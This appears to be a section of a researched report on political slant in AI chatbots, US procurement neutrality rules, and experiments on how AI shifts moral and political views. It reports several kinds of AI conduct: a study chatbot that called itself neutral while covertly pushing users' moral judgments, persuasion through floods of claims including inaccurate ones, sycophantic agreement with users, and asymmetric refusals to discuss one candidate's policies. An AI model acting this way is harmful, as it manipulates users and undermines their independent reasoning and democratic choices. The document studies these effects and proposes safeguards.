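The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any political bias. That figure includes answers about topics like recipes and spreadsheets, and OpenAI says it partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. The rate among political answers would be more informative.

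OpenAI concluded that its models stay close to objective on neutral or mildly slanted questions, but Stray and colleagues found that GPT 5.4's default answers had the widest gap of any model. These results are compatible because OpenAI's grader applied OpenAI's definition of bias, while Stray's participants applied their own, and because GPT 5.4 is newer than any model OpenAI tested. Both studies found that charged questions led to worse answers. The later, independent results from Stray and colleagues fit Anthropic's scores less well. GPT-5 scored 23 points higher than Llama 4 on Anthropic's test, but Stray and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Llama Maverick leaned about equally.

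Stray and colleagues object that the companies' tests are proprietary and opaque, use no human evaluations and cover only the division between American liberals and conservatives. The objection about opacity is unfair to Anthropic, which released its prompts and grading instructions so that anyone can rerun the test. OpenAI published a simplified version of its instructions. The objection about the focus on American politics is mostly right, although OpenAI says early results suggest that the five faults it measures also apply in other regions.

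Anthropic and OpenAI train their models not to volunteer opinions on contested questions. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on statements about its character, one of which lists abortion rights among the subjects on which "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". OpenAI faults a model for "presenting political opinions as its own" instead of attributing them to other people. It links this to a principle in its rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec: ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control.

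In another statement, Anthropic goes further and tells Claude that its role is to inform and that it shouldn't push people to question their perspectives. A model that followed this closely would make a poor Socratic assistant. Anthropic lets developers who use Claude in their own products set different standards within its usage policy. But if the sister opened the ordinary chatbot and asked what it thought of her argument, she might get a summary of the debate when she needed an objection.

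### Neutrality rules for AI that the US government buys

Since July 2025, the US government has required the language models it buys to be neutral. President Trump's Executive Order 14319 sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

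The second principle is mostly about what a developer intends, which none of the four measures can reveal. A model could lean towards one party because of its training text, without anyone intending it.

In December 2025, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to write the principles into new contracts and update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. His memorandum exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the White House budget office decides otherwise. Vendors must provide documentation about the model and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests using prompt pairs on political topics, but Vought sets no pass mark. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government,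 Leaves Key Gaps*, criticised the policy for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Her concern applies to both company tests described above, because one of the company's own models did the main grading in each.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has since softened the wording in its contracts. It circulated drafts in March and June 2026, and according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it issued the final clause on 28 September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with a ban on embedding ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The government can still test a model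 for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

That phrase worries Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. She said in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) that she did not know exactly what it meant and that different people would read it differently. An official could apply it to a moral objection that a model raised without being asked, and some tools for moral reasoning are built to raise such objections.

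The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 for new GSA solicitations, and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking with public comment will follow. The executive order still binds agencies. The Defense Department has kept both original principles. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes new guidance that puts them into contract language and gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that appears to violate them. These rules cover only what the government buys, so a company can sell the public a model that doesn't meet them.

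### Moral questions that don't divide by party

Many moral disagreements do not follow party lines. Stray and colleagues analysed how participants' positions on different issues correlated and found that the main division was between liberals and conservatives. But positions on the death penalty and labour unions were almost unrelated to this division, and many participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others.

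Slant ratings are the least useful measure for contested moral questions. Readers might correctly say that an answer about the death penalty favours neither Democrats nor Republicans even if it argues for abolition throughout. Questionnaires have a similar problem because they place each answer on a political axis. Paired prompts can be applied to moral questions more easily, since a tester can ask for the best case for and against assisted dying without mentioning a party. Maximum equal approval can also be applied to them, because it groups people by their view of the question.

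Equal approval from both sides of a question can hide disagreement within one side. Suppose a survey includes 100 opponents of assisted dying, 60 who object on religious grounds and 40 who fear that disabled people will be pressured into it. An answer that presents only the religious case might win approval from 55 of the first group and 5 of the second. If 60% of supporters also approve, the answer has equal approval on both sides, even though 35 of the 40 people in the second group don't approve of it. Researchers could avoid this by grouping people by their reasons as well as their conclusions.

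An answer can also treat two sides equally while relying on a contested moral theory. Some of Stray and colleagues' participants complained that it was dehumanising for models to apply cost-benefit analysis to moral problems. An answer about assisted dying might weigh the suffering a law would prevent against the number of people it might pressure into dying. This considers the consequences on both sides, but it ignores the views that intentional killing is always wrong and that a competent adult's choice settles the matter. Researchers could test for this by using paired prompts to have a model argue for the same conclusion from different moral outlooks, then checking whether it argues equally well from each.

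Moral reasoning tools often help people over a whole conversation, while Anthropic's test grades one reply to one short prompt. A Socratic assistant could write excellent essays for both sides and still question opponents of assisted dying more harshly than supporters. To check for this, its builder could have people from each side use it, then ask others to rate how hard it pressed each user, without telling the raters which way its questions were meant to push.

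## How an AI can shift moral conclusions

A Socratic assistant that pressed one side harder than the other could change what people conclude without giving a verdict. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot much like this on 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read about a wrong, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated it from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again. Each person did this for eight scenarios. In four conversations, the chatbot discussed the scenario. In the other four, a control chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

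The instructions for the first chatbot described it as an ethics coach "with neutral position", but they also required it to change people's ratings. It had to lower ratings above 5 by bringing up matters such as the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure he was under and whether he could put the harm right. It had to raise ratings below 5 by bringing up foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and the duties of the person's role. It used questions and comparisons, and was instructed never to reveal which way it was pushing. A coach like this could ask a supporter of assisted dying about irreversible mistakes and an opponent about the patient's reasons, and either conversation would look thoughtful to someone who read only that one.

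Of the 47 people who answered the follow-up two weeks later, 26 had rated at least one scenario low enough for the chatbot to push them upwards. Among these 26, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 where the chatbot pushed for strictness, and was 4.67 at the follow-up. Their average fell from 7.49 to 7.10 where it pushed for leniency, and was 6.97 at the follow-up. Among all 47, the push for leniency lowered the average from 7.48 to 6.98, and it was 6.81 at the follow-up. Participants' views on how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved changed less, and less consistently.

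Participants rated the coach no more convincing or likeable than the control chatbot, and Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of its influence. The ratings are indirect evidence, because someone could notice the steering and still find the coach no more convincing than the control.

A bigger weakness is that the coach always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. As with the students' opinions on Sway, high and low ratings tend to drift that way when people answer a second time, even without coaching. The control ratings, which averaged 5.40 at the start, included both high and low ones, so any drift would mostly have cancelled out in the average.

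Teng and colleagues checked for this by dividing the control ratings into those above and below 5. Neither group changed during the five-minute conversations, while the ratings the coach had worked on did, so drift doesn't explain the immediate effect. By the follow-up, however, the high control ratings had fallen and the low ones had risen slightly. The researchers stress that the ratings the coach had lowered did not return to where they started, but they examined the change during the conversation separately from the change afterwards. To show how much of the coach's effect was left after two weeks, they would have to compare the total change in the coached ratings since the first rating with the total change in control ratings from the same half of the scale.

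The control conversations also don't rule out that people moderate their first reaction after thinking for five minutes about a teacher with a ruler, whatever a coach asks them. A stronger experiment would randomly assign the direction in which the coach pushes each person, so that it sometimes pushes people away from the middle, and would include a coach that doesn't push people in either direction.

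### An AI that sets out to persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that an AI can change opinions on purpose. Its four experiments included 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

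People who talked to the debaters moved 8.3 points further towards the proposal than people who had chatted about something non-political, and the AI's effect was 4.6 points larger. Among people who started out opposed, 48% ended up in favour after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p.

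The AI's advantage seems to come from saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. This is the study's most worrying result for a tool meant to help people reason, because it makes a change of mind poor evidence that the user heard something true.

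Most of the effect had faded when the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who talk to a chatbot every week might be affected more, but the experiment did not test repeated conversations.

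The proposals were about public policy, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI could as easily persuade someone that killing is sometimes permissible. A long list of facts may do less to change a conviction that doesn't depend on them. The brother, for example, would probably give up a forecast about pressure on old people sooner than his belief that intentional killing is wrong.

### Slanted writing assistants

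An AI can also supply an opinion without arguing for it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one answer. Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and more likely to hold its opinion in a survey afterwards.

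Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this to moral and political questions in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant answering whether the death penalty should be illegal types "In my view", and the assistant completes the sentence to say that it should be, because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who used the slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. Even those who accepted none of its suggestions moved toward its position. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

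The assistant had more influence than the same suggestions shown as ordinary text, so something about writing with it matters. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People who write alone search their memories for ideas, whereas people who write with an AI spend more of their effort judging and developing its suggestions. That could also explain why rejecting every suggestion gave little protection. If the sister started a letter to her member of parliament and the assistant kept proposing sentences about autonomy, she might delete them all and still write about autonomy, because she had spent the time deciding what was wrong with them.

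### Influence that nobody planned

The developers of the systems above gave them a side or a direction, but other experiments have tested ordinary chatbots. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023). It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against, depending on the wording. The researchers then showed participants one of these answers before asking them to judge one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, a person can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the second, the person can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge.

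The advice changed people's judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Its effect was almost the same whether people were told it came from a chatbot or a human moral adviser. Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without advice, but the judgements they said they would have made still followed the advice they had read. This means many of them had mistaken a more or less arbitrary answer for their own view. By comparison, only 67% thought the other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

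Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but it means the results apply to people who were paying attention, and the effect on everyone who saw the advice was probably smaller. Current models may answer the trolley problem more consistently than the one tested, which would remove the arbitrariness but push all users toward the same answer.

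*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) studied whether AI models shift voters' preferences without being instructed to persuade. The study took place before the 2024 American election, when Joe Biden was still a candidate. Of 935 registered voters, 695 exchanged five messages about the candidates' policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, and the rest wrote down their own thoughts. Participants divided 100 points between Biden and Donald Trump, and Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4 after the conversations. His lead in a simulated vote grew more, from 0.7% to 4.6%, because a small shift was enough to turn an undecided person into a Biden voter.

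Drift towards the middle explains little of this. Biden's share rose from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters, which fits such a drift, but it stayed at 93.1 among his own supporters, where drift would have lowered it. Every model also had an effect in the comparison with the people who wrote alone. Some Trump supporters moved the other way, annoyed by what they saw as the chatbot's left-wing views.

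Stray points out, however, that the researchers had asked the models to include their "own subjective thoughts". The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can influence people when it shares opinions without trying to convert anyone, but not what happens when it withholds its opinions.

### Selection, framing, order and summary

An AI that offers no opinion still decides what to include. Stray lists ways to mislead people using only true statements, such as leaving out key facts, picking unrepresentative examples, presenting some facts as more important than others and casting doubt on a source. Potter and colleagues measured some of this selection by asking 18 models about the effects of Biden's and Trump's policies on 45 topics. The models refused to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies 35.6% of the time, compared with 16.9% for Trump's. When they answered, they wrote about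 170 words on the benefits of Biden's policies and 147 on those of Trump's. A user who asked only one of these questions would not have seen that the other answers differed.

An answer can give each side equal length and still favor one. Suppose an answer on assisted dying has 100 words for each side, but the supporters' paragraph contains five checkable claims and the opponents' contains two claims and some sympathetic phrases. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right that more claims make a text more persuasive, the supporters' paragraph would persuade more people. A builder could count the claims on each side fairly easily.

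Framing is the choice of which values an argument appeals to. *The Moral Debater* (Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that chose arguments for a given side according to the moral concerns they mentioned. It used a psychological theory that sorts these concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. An argument against assisted dying could appeal to care by mentioning patients under pressure, or to purity by saying that life is sacred. The raters generally found morally framed arguments more effective when the arguments challenged their existing views. But there were only six raters, three liberal and three conservative, and their rankings don't show that anyone changed their mind. The study mainly shows that software could match arguments to an audience's values before chatbots were common. A tool that knows a user's values could do the same, and she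 would see only the version chosen for her.

The order in which options are listed can affect which one a model favours. In 100 votes run by Potter and colleagues, a version of Llama 3 without its final training chose Trump 15 times, always when his name came first. A tool that asks a model which side has the stronger case could likewise give users an answer that depends on which side was listed first. None of the experiments on people described so far tested whether order affects them in this way.

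An AI may influence users' moral conclusions most when it summarizes what they said, because it is putting their own view into words. The sister might say, "I'd want a way out if it got unbearable," and the AI might reply, "So you put autonomy above protection." She agrees because this is roughly right, then spends the rest of the conversation defending a ranking she never made. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues see the same risk in their prototype, and think that over many conversations users might adopt its vocabulary instead of finding their own.

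### Whether balanced answers move people

The closest evidence in these experiments suggests that a balanced answer can shift people's opinions, even though people on both sides approve of it. GPT-4 was the least pro-Biden of the three models that Potter and colleagues tested, yet compared with the control group, it moved voters towards Biden at least as much as the others did, perhaps because different voters responded to different things. Undecided people moved most after talking to Llama 3, which favoured Biden most openly. Trump supporters moved more after talking to Claude 3 or GPT-4, and one who had moved said the AI "wasn't biased". People who disagree with a chatbot may be more willing to listen to it if it sounds more even-handed.

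A model with a low overall lean can also lean strongly on particular questions, and someone who asks about a single issue gets the lean on that issue. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters. They found that the models looked moderate only because strongly partisan positions on different topics cancelled out. Voters who discussed one policy issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards its position on average. Familiarity with chatbots and interest in politics made no difference to the size of this shift.

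Other results are more reassuring. The polite rewordings that GPT-3 suggested in conversations about gun laws did not change people's opinions, though they contained no arguments for either side. The Habermas Machine's designers found no link between shifts in opinion and any slant in its statements. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared arguing about a political issue with an AI partner to doing a similar writing task without one. The AI partner's effect depended on which side people argued for. Those who argued for their own side changed their stance more with the AI than without it, but those who had to argue for the other side did not.

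These studies leave open the central question of whether a carefully balanced answer on a moral issue changes readers' opinions. None of them gave one group such an answer and another group something unrelated, then compared their opinions. Stray and colleagues found high approval from both sides for their balanced answers, but this doesn't show that the answers left opinions unchanged, because a reader may approve of an answer that has just changed her mind.

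The direction of a shift is still predictable, because a balanced answer gives most people more new information about the side they know less well. In a country where newspapers mostly support assisted dying, readers will have often seen the case for it but rarely the objections of disability organisations, so an answer that presents both equally well may increase opposition. The same answer could increase support in a devout community. If this is right, a shift would partly reflect which arguments people had missed, and it would be a good thing if those arguments were sound. Builders could test this by asking people beforehand which arguments they already know.

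### Slower effects

The experiments so far cover only one or a few conversations. Critics worry more about the effects of talking to an AI about moral questions for years, and some of these worries are better supported than others.

Sycophancy is visible within a single conversation. In the voter experiment, the models' answers favoured Biden more strongly when the user supported him than when the user supported Trump. Forty-two Biden supporters said that the AI had agreed with them most of the time, compared with six Trump supporters, and many felt that it had reinforced their view. The researchers could hardly measure that reinforcement, because many of these people had already given Biden all 100 points. Such agreement could plausibly make people's moral convictions harder to revise over the years, but a five-message experiment can't show whether it does.

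Belief offloading means letting an AI form, keep or revise one's beliefs. Researchers have measured some parts of this process. The writers who reacted to suggestions left part of the search for ideas to the AI, and the people who mistook ChatGPT's trolley advice for their own judgement had let it form a belief for them without noticing. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also cite a recent study in which repeated use of an AI may have shaped people's values through its framing and vocabulary without their noticing. But they consider it an open question how much people offload their beliefs in everyday use. The extent of offloading also depends on what people do with a view after an AI gives it to them. If the sister takes a view from an AI, then tests it against her brother's objections and comes to understand it, she has offloaded very little.

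In the literature discussed here, the loss of moral skill is a further fear, not a demonstrated effect. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues think that if an AI keeps stating users' values for them, the users may become worse at the moral reasoning the tool was supposed to strengthen. They present this as a risk for designers to guard against. Changed opinions would not be evidence of it, because someone can change her mind through better reasoning. The relevant sign would be that a regular user, working without the AI, has more trouble than before explaining why she holds a view or answering a new objection.

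There is more evidence about whether AI makes people's writing more alike than about whether it does the same to their moral views. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises research in which essays became more or less alike depending on how varied an assistant's suggestions were. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Indian writers who used an AI described their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms. Something similar could happen to moral vocabulary, so that a family used to talking about duty to parents began to talk about autonomy and consent. The models were also alike, at least in 2024. When Potter and colleagues had 18 of them vote 100 times each, 16 chose Biden every time. People who relied on such models would hear fewer views than the number of products suggests. These findings don't show whether people's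 moral views have in fact become more alike.

The last worry is that people will talk to an AI instead of to one another. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues cite evidence that people fear judgement less when they talk to a chatbot. One man who moved away from Trump in the voter experiment called his conversation with the AI the best he had ever had with anyone about politics. These findings show that people can find an AI attractive to talk to, but they don't show that anyone has stopped talking to their family. In the same experiment, only two of the 58 Trump supporters who had moved towards Biden liked AI less afterwards, whereas the 32 whose support for Trump stayed the same or grew had come to view it less favourably. If the people a chatbot persuades keep using it and the rest stop, its regular users will increasingly be people who agree with it.

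### The case that this is ordinary influence

A sceptic could reply that this looks more like an old human habit than a new power of AI, since people have always taken moral views from others. The sister might ask a friend, a priest or her usual newspaper about assisted dying, and none of them would be neutral. In the trolley experiment, a human adviser influenced people about as much as ChatGPT did. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice also had about the same effect as an expert's. The advice didn't sway every decision, and it had less effect on those based on negative emotions. People who were most afraid of being wrong were the most open to ChatGPT's advice, and they were more open to experts' advice too.

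The sceptic can add that good arguments ought to change minds, so a tool should not aim to leave opinions unchanged. Some of Potter's participants said that the AI had told them useful things about the candidates' policies. A voter who changes her mind because she has learned more about the policies is doing what voters in a democracy are supposed to do. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that persuasive AI could leave people better informed. In their experiments, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. They also point out that much ordinary campaigning is misleading.

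This is a strong reply to anyone who treats every shift as manipulation, but a weaker defence of the systems described above, because it leaves out what makes the influence of friends and newspapers tolerable. The sister knows what her priest thinks about killing and which party her newspaper supports, so she can allow for their views. The participants in Hong Kong could not do this with a coach that called itself neutral while pushing one person up and another down. Friends also disagree with one another, whereas a popular chatbot can push all its users the same way, and changing a small number of votes can decide a close election. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers who studied writing assistants, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough.

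Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related concern about who controls the systems. A company that builds the most persuasive model can decide which positions the model will argue for, so it gains influence even if everyone has equal access to the model. Newspaper owners have similar power, but what they print is public, while nobody outside the company can see what a chatbot tells other users.

The claim that good arguments should persuade also depends on people being able to recognise them. In the experiments with debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The sceptic is right that an AI which changes its users' minds may be helping them, but the change alone doesn't show this, so someone has to check the arguments.

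### How the safeguards compare with the evidence

Many tools ask users to confirm a summary of their view before continuing. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call this step in CONSIDER a "partial check". It should catch a plain mistake, such as a summary that turns "some patients" into "all patients". It will be less effective against gradual influence, because the conversation may already have changed what sounds right to the user by the time she confirms the summary. Most people in the writing experiments thought slanted suggestions were balanced, and most people in the trolley experiment thought judgements they had taken from the AI were their own. The check would be stronger if the tool saved what the user wrote before the AI said anything and showed it beside the summary.

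Disclosure hasn't done much to reduce AI influence. Telling people that advice came from a chatbot made little difference in the trolley experiment, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned people that the writing assistant was biased, either before or after they used it, and neither warning reduced the effect. A builder therefore can't defend a slanted tool by saying that its users knew about the slant. People still have a right to know what they are talking to, and published instructions would have exposed the coach in Hong Kong to anyone who read them.

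Consulting several models can expose unreliable answers, just as asking ChatGPT the trolley question twice in 2022 might have revealed a contradiction. Krügel and colleagues similarly recommend asking the chatbot for alternative arguments. A second model is less useful if it shares the first one's lean, as most of the models that voted for Biden did. Models differ more on some issues than on others, so a tool could choose models that testers have found to disagree on the question at hand. Users should not count agreement between models as several independent opinions.

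An outside audit could catch influence that individual users can't, but auditors who read one transcript at a time would probably pass the coach from Hong Kong, since its questions were polite and relevant. They would see which way it steered people only by comparing users who had started with opposite views about the same scenario. Auditors should therefore test the tool with simulated users who hold different opinions, count the objections and factual claims that each one receives, and check the claims for accuracy. They should also measure real users' opinions before and after they use the tool, compare the changes with those in a control group, and look for the cause of any shift. Measuring the model's own lean isn't enough. Potter and colleagues reduced that lean in two Llama models by adjusting their internal workings, but their results for GPT-4 suggest that a smaller lean doesn't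 guarantee a smaller effect on users.

Naaman turns to AI only after he has written down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea was his. An AI can apply the same habit by asking users for their reasons first. The research on reactive writing supports this, because it lets people search their memories before the AI gives them something to react to. But people can still be swayed. The coach in Hong Kong asked people for the reasons behind their ratings before it offered its comparisons, and their judgments still shifted. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes a simpler task, in which people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw a biased AI's answer. They switched in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Writing first is still useful because it leaves a record. The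 sister can reread what she thought about assisted dying before the conversation and ask which argument changed her mind, and whether she could defend it to her brother.

Limiting an AI to short messages at human speed is a less familiar safeguard, but it has better experimental support. When Hackenburg and colleagues did this, the AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of a well-prepared debater. A tool for moral reasoning could do the same by raising one objection at a time and waiting for an answer. Users would hear fewer arguments in each conversation and might miss an important one, but they would have more time to judge each argument they heard.
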